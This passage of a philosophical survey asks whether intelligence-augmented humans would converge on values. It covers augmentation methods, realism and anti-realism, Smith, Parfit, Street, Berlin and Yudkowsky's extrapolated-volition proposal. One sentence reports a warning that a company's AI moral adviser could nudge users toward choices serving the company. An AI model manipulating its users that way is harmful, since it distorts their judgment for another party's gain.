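# Would more intelligent, augmented humans come to agree on questions of value?

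## What the question asks

Intelligence augmentation is any means of making humans think better than they now can, whether through biological changes, devices in or on the body, or software they think with. Some people expect that if augmentation raised people's intelligence far above its present level, and those people talked to one another, they would disagree less about what is right, good or beautiful. Others expect disagreement about values to survive any increase in intelligence, and still others think some disputes would end while others would not. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The answer also depends on why people disagree now and what happens to their opinions when they learn more or reason better.

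### The means of augmentation

Thinking better can mean several things. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) divides cognition into perception (taking in information), attention (selecting from it), understanding (representing it), memory (keeping it) and reasoning (using it to guide behaviour). An intervention may improve one of these without affecting the others, or improve one and worsen another. For example, a stimulant that keeps someone awake also prevents the memory consolidation that happens during sleep.

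Drugs tend to have broad but modest effects. Bostrom and Roache put the typical gain at 10 to 20 per cent on a laboratory task, and were unsure how far such gains carried over to ordinary work. Mental techniques and external tools tend to have larger but narrower effects. Mnemonic tricks, for example, can raise performance on a specific memorisation task by 1,000 per cent or more but do little for other tasks.

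Brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to a computer through sensors outside the skull or surgically implanted electrodes. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025, first published in 2023) describes them as mainly therapeutic. They let paralysed people operate a tablet, a wheelchair or a speech synthesiser by thought. The existing uses for healthy people mostly concerned attention. One company sold headbands that record brain activity to show a teacher how closely a pupil is concentrating, though critics questioned whether they work.

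Software supports memory and reasoning from outside the head. Erler and Müller hesitate to call this enhancement, because a calculator multiplies for its user without improving the user's own arithmetic. They use the wider term "intellectual augmentation" to cover both enhancement and this kind of support. The wider term suits a question about agreement, since a person who reaches a better-informed opinion with a machine's help still holds that opinion.

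Some proposals for software bear directly on ethics. Savulescu, Maslen and Giubilini have suggested a moral adviser that takes its user's stated values as given and works out what they imply in a particular situation. Lara and Deckers prefer a system that questions its user in the manner of Socrates. The choice of design could matter a good deal. A system that only draws out the consequences of people's values would make two opponents more consistent, and might leave them exactly as opposed as before, whereas questioning could in principle move the values themselves. (A drug or implant might also change what its user wants, which is a different matter from helping them think.)

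The methods available in 2026 fall far short of producing the intelligence that the question supposes. The newest one sold commercially is embryo selection, in which companies compute a polygenic score (a sum of thousands of small genetic influences) for each embryo from an IVF cycle, and parents choose which to implant. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), one of these companies, Nucleus Genomics, claims that the top-scoring embryo of ten would gain about 7 IQ points over an average one, or roughly half a standard deviation. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 3 points. The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026)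 advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for disease, and places selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. Embryo selection also cannot raise the intelligence of anyone already alive, as *SFF's HSEE grant round* acknowledges while arguing for more research on the method. AI software, by contrast, already helps adults retrieve information and write code, but *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns that people risk losing skills they no longer exercise, as drivers who follow GPS may lose their sense of direction.

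Nobody has observed a population of greatly augmented people, so the evidence has to come from differences among existing people, studies of how learning and discussion affect opinions, and arguments about what better thinking could change.

### What would count as agreement

Consensus means that nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer to a question. Convergence means that views become more alike over time, though they may not reach consensus. Neither term specifies what people agree about.

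People can give the same verdict on a case while holding different principles. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience, while preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both normally count good health as good for someone, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out, but neither values health for its own sake. They could stop agreeing in new circumstances. With powerful enough technology, a life arranged for maximum pleasure might become a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and the two groups would then rank that life very differently. People can also share a principle and reach different verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses the possibility that two societies may judge polygamy differently because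 their conditions differ, even though both derive their judgment from the same basic principle.

People can agree about what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Someone may accept that they ought to give more to charity and still not give. Philosophers dispute how to describe such a person. Internalists hold that anyone who judges an act wrong is already somewhat averse to doing it, while externalists think a person can sincerely make that judgment and feel no aversion. If the externalists are right, the members of a society could agree on every moral question and behave as they did before. Motivational convergence, meaning agreement that extends to what people are moved to do, is therefore more demanding than agreement in belief. Even motives that match in form can conflict, as when two hungry people each want, above all, food for themselves.

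Agreement can also cover more or fewer questions. Nearly everyone who works on ethics accepts that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children, but people still disagree about capital punishment and eating meat. Whether agreement on most questions is enough depends on its purpose. It may well be enough for two groups to live under the same laws. Forethought sets a much higher standard because it holds that only a narrow range of possible futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. If that is right, two groups that agree on nearly everything could each think that the other's ideal future would lose most of what matters.

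The remaining differences may be quite fine-grained. Two people might both accept classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, and still rank kinds of experience differently. Such a ranking can be a free parameter, a choice within a moral view that facts and consistency don't settle. So one writer can predict consensus on cruelty and another can predict permanent disagreement about which experiences are best without contradicting each other, although both may present their claim as an answer to whether augmented people would agree.

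### A dispute over euthanasia

A disagreement about values is derivative if it would end once the parties agreed on the facts and reasoned without error, and fundamental if it would remain even then. Most real disputes mix the two, including the one over whether euthanasia should be legal.

Suppose that Anna wants the law to let doctors end the life of a terminally ill patient who asks for it, and Ben wants this to stay a crime. Much of their argument will concern matters that research could in principle settle:

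- how reliably doctors can tell that a patient has only months to live;
- whether good palliative care would relieve the suffering behind most requests;
- how many requests come from treatable depression, and how many patients would change their minds if they waited;
- whether relatives, or the cost of care, would push people into asking;
- whether a law for the dying would later extend to people who are not dying;
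- whether patients would come to trust their doctors less.

Now suppose researchers answer all of these questions, and Anna and Ben both accept the answers. Ben may have opposed the law only because he expected it to put pressure on the old and the poor. If safeguards turn out to prevent that pressure, he has no objection left, and the disagreement was derivative. Forethought uses euthanasia to make this point, noting that two people can disagree about legalisation solely because they expect different consequences for society.

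Better reasoning might help as well, though less predictably. Suppose Ben objects to any interference with the natural time of death but approves of ventilators. Once Anna points out the conflict, he has to give something up, but logic doesn't determine what. He may drop his objection to euthanasia, or he may turn against ventilators and end up further from Anna's view than he began. Either route could lead him to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone has adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit.

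Other disagreements might remain even if the two agreed on the facts. Ben may believe that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong even when that person asks for it and would be better off dead. Nothing on the list bears on this. Or the two may agree that, under the best possible safeguards, one patient in a thousand will die who would have recovered the wish to live, but disagree about whether relief for the others justifies that death. They might even accept the same rule, that a doctor must respect the patient's dignity, and draw opposite conclusions from it about the same patient.

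The philosopher Margit Sutrop proposes four sources of moral disagreement, which help to sort the disagreements that remain: people have different conceptions of a good life, tied to their identities; they hold fundamental values that lack a common measure; they are moved by different reasons; and they differ over what morality is. Ben's idea of a good death may be part of his religion, and he and Anna may find no scale on which to compare a patient's freedom to choose with the sanctity of life. Argument might still resolve these differences. Ben might lose his religion after thinking about it for longer, and the disagreement would then have been derivative, at least if his religious beliefs were factual mistakes.

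This last possibility shows that the distinction is hard to apply, because people disagree about what counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moral disagreements "radical" if they would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope to achieve, which is very close to what makes a disagreement fundamental. Identifying radical disputes requires a list of the shortcomings that favourable circumstances would remove. False beliefs and faulty logic belong on it, and probably self-interest and prejudice. Emotion is harder to place. A clearer thinker would not feel Ben's horror at a lethal injection if it distorts his judgment, but if the horror is how he notices something morally important, a thinker without it would be missing evidence.

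### Truth and convergence

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If slavery is wrong in the realist's sense, it would still be wrong in a world where everybody, slaves included, approved of it. Realists disagree about the nature of these truths. In *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, David Enoch defends a strong version of realism, on which moral truths are perfectly objective and cannot be reduced to natural facts. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact.

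Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral claim is true independently of what people think or want. John Mackie thought there are no moral facts, so everyone who calls an act wrong is mistaken. Non-cognitivists think moral judgments are attitudes, such as dislike or desire, rather than beliefs, so they see moral disagreement as a conflict of attitudes. Subjectivists think moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on what the speaker prefers, or would prefer after ideal reflection. Forethought observes that philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak kind of realism, but it counts as anti-realism here because it makes moral truth depend on what someone wants.

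Whether moral realism is true does not settle whether minds would converge. Inferring convergence from realism requires a premise that David Wiggins stated: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." A realist can reject this premise by arguing that some moral truths are beyond human reach, and can add that some moral questions have no determinate answer. But most realists want to say that people can know some moral truths, so they cannot make this argument about all of them. An anti-realist may expect a good deal of agreement simply because humans want similar things.

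People may also converge on an error. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after heavy pressure from the US federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The pressure explains the change of view whether or not polygamy is wrong. Mackie similarly thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Augmentation could create new influences of this kind. Erler and Müller warn that a manufacturer might design an AI adviser to nudge its users towards choices that serve the company. If most people consulted that adviser, their views could grow more alike for reasons unrelated to the merits.

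A moral truth may also fail to persuade people. Writers at Forethought think that if moral realism is correct, the right moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. People who suspected that a moral belief would move them to act against their own interests might choose not to examine the arguments for it. Agreement among augmented people would therefore be good evidence of moral truth only if we knew that their sensitivity to reasons had produced it, and continued disagreement would not prove that there was no moral truth.

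The positions differ on four points. The first is how much of today's disagreement comes from error, the part that better information and reasoning could most directly remove. The second is whether higher intelligence shifts people's values in one direction, wherever they start. The third is whether discussion would bring good reasoners to agree or only give each side better arguments for what it already believed. The fourth is whether idealised reflection would lead everyone to the same values, or lead people who start from different values to different end points. Idealised reflection is the thinking a person would do with full information, no errors of reasoning and as much time as needed.

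## The case that more intelligent people would come to agree

People who expect convergence usually start from the causes of present disagreement. Their argument has three premises:

1. Much of today's moral disagreement comes from ignorance, bias and bad reasoning.
2. Augmentation would reduce all three.
3. The disagreement that remains without them is small, or shrinks as people think further.

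If all of this is true, greatly augmented people who talked to one another would agree about values far more than people do now. The first two premises alone imply only that many derivative disagreements would end, not how much fundamental disagreement would remain. Mistakes can also produce agreement. Two farmers may agree about slaughter only because both believe that animals feel no pain, and they may disagree once they learn otherwise. Removing error therefore reduces total disagreement only if error causes disagreement more often than it causes agreement. Optimists need some further reason to accept the third premise, and they have offered several.

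Forethought, which doubts the conclusion, states the first premise precisely. It counts both disputes about facts and "transparent" errors, which are mistakes in reasoning from shared principles that people recognise once someone points them out. Ben's inconsistency about ventilators could be one of these. Some people expect much more than the removal of such errors. A surprising number of commenters on Forethought's drafts thought that even a global dictator, in good conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable and then want to bring it about. They predicted motivational convergence as well as agreement in belief.

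### Smith on fully rational desires

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives philosophical grounds for expecting desires to converge. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) summarises the puzzle Smith addresses. Moral judgments seem to be objective and to move people to act, yet on the theory Smith accepts, motivation depends on desires, which are subjective. Smith's solution ties what people have reason to do to what they would want if fully rational. If all fully rational people would want the same thing done in a given situation, the reason to do it is both objective and linked to motivation.

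Smith takes the core of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options adequately, finding the means to one's ends, and working out what a vague goal, such as an entertaining evening, would involve. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith also requires freedom from depression, apathy and similar states, and a concern that one's desires as a whole be coherent and justified. Augmentation could bring people closer to several of these conditions, though no brain could hold every relevant truth.

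The conditions do not mention convergence, and Smith (2024) recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* why he added it. A person's desires could be general, coherent and unified but still idiosyncratic, and if such desires fixed what was desirable, morality would vary from person to person. He therefore counted something as desirable only if all fully rational people would converge on desiring it. This requirement states what would have to be true for anything to be desirable. It is not evidence that anyone would converge, and Smith treated whether anything is desirable as a separate stage of the argument.

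He relied on history for that stage. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes his claim that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths" (truths people can know by reflection alone). The inference depends on argument having produced the agreement, so it fails where people came to agree because of pressure or convenience, as when the Mormons gave up polygamy.

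A sceptic may also ask what could make people's desires converge, since moral truths have no causal effect on anyone. Smith replies that the same is true of all a priori facts, yet few would conclude that reasoners could never agree about them. *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post on the argument, objects that convergence is not reassuring if it has to be secured by radically reinterpreting what people believe and want. The comparison left the blogger more sceptical about a priori truth and no less sceptical about shared values.

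### How much would rational people have to share?

Sobel doubts that Smith's conditions would lead people to the same desires. Some differences seem immune to reasoning. For example, no amount of information seems likely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith has a good answer to this example. He treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine if he preferred wine. People with different tastes could therefore all want the same thing for someone with a particular taste.

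This works only for preferences that people would happily exchange for others. Sobel borrows a contrast between tastes and ideals from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants to refrain from cruelty even if he someday comes to desire it. For desires to converge fully, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are ideals, and then share those ideals.

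Those ideals extend beyond morality. One person may want to dress fashionably even in a future where she has stopped caring about fashion, while her friend treats clothes as a matter of taste. She can want this without thinking her friend immoral or irrational. Gibbard calls such commitments existential because they concern what kind of person to be and because the people who hold them do not think rationality requires them. Sobel argues that, on Smith's view, becoming fully rational would have to either eliminate these ideals or show that the people who hold them are wrong about them.

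The objection is strongest against complete convergence. Sobel himself notes that Smith could give up agreement in all desires and still hope for agreement about right and wrong. A society that agreed about cruelty and justice but argued about clothes would have most of the agreement the optimist expects. It is less clear that people would agree on where personal ideals stop and morality begins. For example, one person regards chastity as a way of life she has chosen, while another regards it as everyone's duty.

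Smith also argued that desires which other rational people would not share are arbitrary, and that arbitrary desires cannot give anyone a reason to act. If so, anyone who is certain they have reasons to act also has grounds to expect convergence. Sobel objects that he can coherently think his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, even though he could be perfectly rational without that liking. He adds that Smith's view has an awkward implication, since a woman who deliberated flawlessly, and then learned that others had deliberated just as well and reached different desires, would discover that she had no reason to do anything.

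### The charge that "fully rational" assumes the answer

If people count as having deliberated properly only when they reach approved conclusions, then everyone who deliberates properly will agree by definition, and the claim that they would converge predicts nothing about real people. Sobel accepts that Smith avoids this problem, because Smith's conditions describe a procedure and leave its result open.

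But neutral, procedural conditions give less support to optimism. Smith now says that people can want very different things without any apparent failure of generality, coherence or unity. Someone could therefore meet these conditions and still have different desires from everyone else. The optimist needs evidence that the procedure leads real people to similar desires, which a definition of rationality cannot provide.

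Gilbert Harman illustrates the difficulty with a "successful criminal" who is well informed, reasons well and does not care about his victims. Smith replied that such a man is arrogant, because he keeps to his opinion against nearly everyone else's without good grounds for thinking he knows better. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* judges that reply inadequate and notes that Smith's test for moral facts appears to require unanimity, which a single fully rational dissenter would break. Consensus among augmented people does not require unanimity, so a few reflective criminals would not prevent it, though a large minority would.

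Smith no longer relies on the argument of the 1994 book. He still thinks much of it survives, but says its route to a theory of value "leads to a dead end". He now begins from what it is to be an agent, a being that can know what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. He argues that all reflective agents are subject to certain moral requirements, and that anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world can think in the moral terms he has in mind. If he is right, more intelligent people would have a common starting point in ethics however much their desires differed. But we still wouldn't know how many of them would recognise the requirements or care about them.

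### Parfit's conditions

Derek Parfit, in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), makes a claim about beliefs, which is easier to defend than one about desires. He predicts that people would have similar normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is good and what there is reason to do, if everyone:

- knew all the relevant non-normative facts;
- used the same normative concepts;
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
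- was free from distorting influences.

Parfit believed that people can recognise some normative truths by thinking about them, and he accepted that this view would be hard to defend if people in ideal conditions still disagreed deeply. He was in effect accepting something close to Wiggins's premise that people come to agree on what is true in favourable circumstances.

Augmentation would help with some of his conditions more than others. Better memory and faster learning would bring people closer to knowing the facts, and stronger reasoning would help them follow the arguments. Shared concepts might come from long discussion. It is much less obvious that intelligence removes distorting influences. A brilliant landowner still profits from believing that land should not be taxed, and may be unusually good at finding arguments for that belief. The second premise of the optimistic argument is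 therefore weakest on bias.

Parfit's claim is also open to the charge of assuming the answer. If the only evidence that Ben suffers from a distorting influence is that he still opposes euthanasia, no disagreement could count against the claim. Testing it requires independent evidence of the distortion, such as Ben's opinion changing with his financial interests.

### What people would want if they had grown up together

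*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) describes idealised reflection in more detail, as part of a proposal about what goal to give an extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky did not trust any programmer to write down the correct morality, so he suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Decision and volition can differ much more on moral questions. Yudkowsky extends the idea by having the AI consider what people would want if they knew more, thought faster (which for him includes thinking more intelligently), were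 more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". In principle, this means predicting what someone would think after receiving new knowledge, spending a year on the question, or maturing for another fifty years.

Becoming the person one wishes to be can also change one's motives. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Someone who only thought faster might keep the hatred and plan the murder better. Agreement reached this way therefore depends on what people wish to become as well as on their intelligence.

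Growing up together would also let people influence one another. Yudkowsky did not want to predict what people would conclude alone in a padded cell, partly because he thought social life makes people kinder. Formal results also establish when rational people who exchange opinions must agree, but his reason was about moral growth.

The proposal assumes less convergence than its name might suggest. Yudkowsky has the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and leave options open where they do not. Coherence depends on how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing about one particular future. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would be more likely to converge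 where the need was more obvious, and he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of what to care about for everyone to discover.

He also described a way for convergence to go badly. Perhaps only a fifth of humanity would care about fairness after reflection, while the other four-fifths became consistently selfish. The majority might then permit anyone with enough computing power to create innocent beings and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. He called this a real possibility. His proposal included no rule against it, because he thought programmers who added one would be imposing their own morality on everyone else.

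In one of his thought experiments, Islamist terrorists are building such an AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He suggests they might accept his procedure because they expect that people who thought for longer would all convert to Islam. An atheist could accept it while expecting everyone to become an atheist. Both would predict convergence, and at least one of them would be wrong about what people would agree on. The feeling that others would come to agree if they thought harder is therefore poor evidence that they would.

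### Minds better suited to philosophy

Other writers focus more on the difficulty of the questions than on the conditions under which people discuss them. Walker's *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002) starts from the gap between philosophers' hope for a final theory of everything and what humans can achieve. Some philosophers respond by lowering the ambition, while Thomas Nagel keeps it and accepts that humans will not fulfil it. Walker proposes making philosophers who are better able to fulfil it.

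Walker offers the idea as a hypothesis to test. A primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres (a human's is roughly 1,300) might exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, and might understand correspondingly more of the universe. He concedes that a brain's size may matter less than its organisation, and mentions selective breeding and computers as alternatives.

Walker's account of human limits suggests a source of disagreement that the first premise leaves out. People can be wrong because they choose badly between the theories in front of them, or because nobody is able to think of the true one. In his example from cosmology, scientists might argue over whether the universe began in a big bang or has always been much as it is now, when the truth is a third theory too complex for any human to conceive. If ethics is similar, utilitarians and their opponents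 may be stuck because both sides lack a concept they need. More information and more careful logic would not end their dispute, but a mind able to form the concept might.

Nick Bostrom makes a related suggestion in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Forethought quotes. He speculates that progress on the oldest problems of philosophy may be slow because of the limits of the human cortex, and that the most celebrated philosophers can only just do philosophy, as a dog can only just walk on its hind legs. If he is right, past deadlock is weaker evidence that the deadlock is permanent. But we would expect the same deadlock if some questions had no answer, so the history of philosophy does not favour Bostrom's explanation over that one. Neither he nor Walker shows that better philosophers would agree about values. Walker's subject is a complete theory, and such a theory might include the conclusion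 that some choices between values have no correct answer.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further on ethics. He compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which experts eventually work out by reasoning. If cognitively enhanced beings were much better moral reasoners, unenhanced people would have good reason to defer to them. He concludes that enhanced beings would probably decide that they had a higher moral status than ordinary humans and might be entitled to sacrifice them, and that ordinary humans would have grounds to believe this.

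David Wasserman doubts that enhanced beings would reach that conclusion in good faith, and that ordinary people ought to accept it if they did. He considers Agar's confidence in moral enlightenment extreme even for a moral realist. Agar cites Smith in support, but Smith pointed only to slow, halting progress toward consensus on matters that had once seemed intractable, such as slavery and democracy. That is very different from a subject in which experts settle questions by proof.

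The comparison with mathematics is also weak on how disputes are settled, which matters most for agreement. Mathematicians disagree about which conjectures are true, but they largely agree about what would prove one, so a proof can end a dispute. Moral philosophers have no such test. When plausible premises lead to a conclusion that seems monstrous, one philosopher accepts the conclusion, another rejects a premise, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake. Enhanced reasoners might find a test, but Agar's analogy rests on the assumption that one exists.

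If ordinary people deferred to enhanced people on moral questions, nearly everyone might give the same answers, even though only the enhanced could follow the reasons for them.

### Agreement without moral truth

Anti-realists also have reason to be optimistic about agreement. Humans share an evolutionary history that shaped their moral feelings, and all groups face similar problems, such as how to prevent theft, ensure that people keep promises, and divide resources. Some rules solve these problems better than others. People who think carefully about how to live together may therefore arrive at similar rules from different starting points, whether or not moral truths exist.

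Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses evolved camera-like eyes independently because such eyes solve a problem both faced. More intelligent people might converge on values in a similar way. Ordinary experience gives this some support. People who reflect on a moral question sometimes reach conclusions they could have defended to their earlier selves, and many are more willing to move towards the view of someone who has thought about the matter for longer. This suggests that humans share some methods of moral thinking as well as some moral assumptions. But conformity could explain part of this pattern, and people tend to be less confident that they would converge with distant cultures than with their own.

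The argument also supports some kinds of agreement more than others. A society whose members care above all about making paperclips and one whose members care above all about making staples would probably both forbid stealing and try to use their resources efficiently, because this would help each produce more of what it wants. A visitor who read their laws might think they had the same morality. But they would still disagree about what to make, and greater intelligence would only help each make more of its own product. Human beings have far more in common, and human morality may contain fewer commitments like those to paperclips and staples. If it contains any, shared problems would lead augmented people to agree about how to live together sooner than about what is worth pursuing for its own sake.

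## The case that disagreement would persist

People who expect disagreement to last think humans are like makers of paperclips and makers of staples, who could live under the same laws and still want different things, although human aims are much closer together. Some base their case on how people acquire moral views, and others on what a person who made no mistakes could still value. Pluralists think the goods themselves conflict, so they expect clearer thinking to reveal the conflict more fully.

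### Moral codes and ways of life

John Mackie's argument from relativity, in *Ethics* (1977), starts from the fact that moral codes vary between societies, periods, and groups within a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* adds that moral disputes are often unusually hard to settle. Mackie knew that disagreement alone doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about, since scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree because they speculate from inadequate evidence, whereas people's moral codes reflect the ways of life they take part in. He found this more plausible than the view that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly.

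If Mackie is right that people take their values from how they live, raising their intelligence would not remove the cause of disagreement. Augmented herders and traders would still live differently, and each group would defend its own values with better arguments. They would come to agree if their lives became more alike, but augmentation might make their lives either more or less alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People may approve of monogamy because they practise it, and monogamy may also be the best arrangement. So the argument gives little direct support to his conclusion that there are no moral facts. But this reply defends realism better than it supports the prediction of convergence. If people's ways of life cause their moral beliefs, those beliefs will vary with their ways of life whether or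 not a moral truth exists. The same explanation might also apply to past agreement. Smith inferred from the modern consensus on slavery that people were converging on moral truths, but if a change in how people lived produced that consensus, we can learn little from it about whether argument can bring people to agree.

A more direct reply is that ways of life would stop shaping the values of people who thought hard enough. Derek Parfit suggested something similar in 1984, when he wrote that people had pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time. Religion had constrained moral inquiry, much as it constrained the study of nature before the scientific revolution, so he thought it reasonable to hope for the kind of convergence found in the sciences. Each further century of secular ethics without convergence would weaken that hope. But Parfit identified a gap in Mackie's evidence. Most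 of the people whose codes Mackie had in mind never examined those codes at length, so their disagreements are much better evidence of where moral views come from than of which views would survive examination.

### Coherent eccentrics

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street considers "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and depend on no factual mistake. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people. Another devotes his life to counting blades of grass, and a third to clasping his hands. Asking this Caligula to be more consistent would not change his values, because they are already consistent. Street is a constructivist, which here means that she thinks a person's reasons come from what that person values. She therefore holds that what matters to someone depends on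 the values they start from, which could have been different.

If people with eccentric values can be fully informed and consistent, facts and logic do not determine a single set of values. Augmentation could give everyone perfect information and flawless reasoning, but a Caligula who valued torture would still value it and would become better at arranging it.

Parfit, who predicted that people in ideal conditions would hold similar normative beliefs, thought some preferences were consistent but irrational. He imagined a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has all the facts, but Parfit thought the day of the week gave him no reason to mind a pain less.

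Street replies that the man looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two versions she distinguishes. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets his choice, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. In the other, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. He might then be as calm as a Buddhist monk who has detached himself from the pain of hot coals, and would hardly suffer, so it wouldn't be crazy for him to schedule an operation for that day.

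The post responds with a case in which the man would not be calm. He must choose between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The first, on a Tuesday, would convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself, and then make him suffer intensely. The second, on a Wednesday, would make him suffer moderately. If he chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the first, he accepts worse suffering purely because of the day, which is as irrational as ever, according to the post.

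This is a good answer to the version with the calm monk, but its last step appeals to intuition. The man who chooses the Tuesday session has not contradicted himself. Parfit objects that the man fails to recognise a reason, and it's unclear whether more intelligence would help him recognise it. William Tolhurst made a similar point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He argued that for any moral belief, another person could share the believer's non-moral beliefs and reason equally well, yet reject it. A realist can answer that people have a special ability to detect moral truth, which the other person lacks. Tolhurst thought this answer would leave the realist with a good deal to explain. An optimist who relies on it must also explain why greater intelligence would strengthen that ability.

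Street also uses the eccentrics to argue against realism. If moral truth is independent of what anyone values, she says, then holding the true values is like holding a winning lottery ticket, and we should expect to have lost, like Caligula and the grass-counter. *Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, whereas we need not give every coherent set of values an equal chance of being true. This is a reasonable defence of our confidence in our own values, but it does not help predict agreement, because Caligula would still hold his values even if they had almost no chance of being true.

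The most important reply for augmented people is that such eccentrics may never exist. Street accepts that real human beings are unlikely to meet her conditions. Actual cruel people usually also want to be loved or admired, or tell themselves that their victims deserve it, so argument can appeal to those wants or challenge those beliefs. There can also be consensus with a few exceptions. The possibility of a coherent Caligula therefore shows that reason does not guarantee agreement, but it gives little ground for expecting many people like him.

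However, milder versions of the same difference are common. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) asks when actual disagreement adds anything to the recognition that rival coherent views are possible. It does here, because it shows which starting points people actually have. One ordinary woman would lie to the police to protect her brother, another would turn hers in, and each may be able to make the rest of her values fit that choice.

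### Goods that have no common measure

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that conflict between values is part of the human condition. He thought that people pursue several ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality, and that more of one can mean less of another. If a society leaves the strong free to do as they like, the weak suffer, but protecting the weak restricts somebody's freedom. This conflict can arise even when everyone understands liberty and equality correctly. Berlin concluded that a perfect society, in which all good things fit together, was impossible in principle.

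Value pluralists deny that goods can always be measured on a common scale, as apples and bread can be measured in money. Such a scale would make conflicts between goods easy to settle. One way to test for it is to make a small improvement to one option. Suppose a city can afford either a hospice or a concert hall, and Anna thinks neither would be better than the other. If she thought them exactly equal in value, adding a slightly larger car park to the concert hall should make her prefer it. It probably doesn't, in which case she did not think them equal and has no common scale for comparing them.

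Berlin believed that human values are limited in number, that people can understand values they do not share, and that some acts violate standards nearly all societies recognise. His view therefore allows for wide agreement about what is good, but it rules out a single correct way of combining those goods that every clear thinker would eventually discover.

The best reply is that people can often rank plural goods without a common measure. Most people would accept a one-minute delay at an airport to prevent a bombing, although liberty and safety are different kinds of good. A large amount of one good can outweigh a trivial amount of another, so goods can be incomparable only when the amounts at stake are more closely matched. Augmented people might reduce the number of such cases by noticing more of what is at stake. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) said he went further than most philosophers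 in holding that truths about relative value are often indeterminate or imprecise. But one outcome can be clearly better than another even when there is no fact about exactly how much better it is.

Pluralism also need not lead people to hold different beliefs. If neither the hospice nor the concert hall is better, two people who understand this will agree that neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related difficulty for realists who explain moral disputes by saying some questions have no determinate answer. Competent inquirers would presumably notice this and stop holding confident opinions, yet in the fiercest disputes both sides remain confident. Either they have missed that the question has no determinate answer, a mistake augmentation might correct, or the dispute has some other source.

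Augmented humans could agree about values and still disagree about what to do. If a city had to choose between building a hospice and a concert hall, two augmented residents could agree on everything there is to know about the value of each and vote differently.

### Rawls's burdens of judgment

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls lists six sources of disagreement among reasonable people, even when none of them is selfish, prejudiced or foolish. He called these sources the burdens of judgment. Greater intelligence would affect some of them differently from others.

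1. The evidence is complex and conflicting. Intelligence would reduce this a great deal. Someone who can read every study of palliative care, and spot the flawed ones, has to guess less. But some evidence will never exist, such as how a law would have worked in a country that never passed it.
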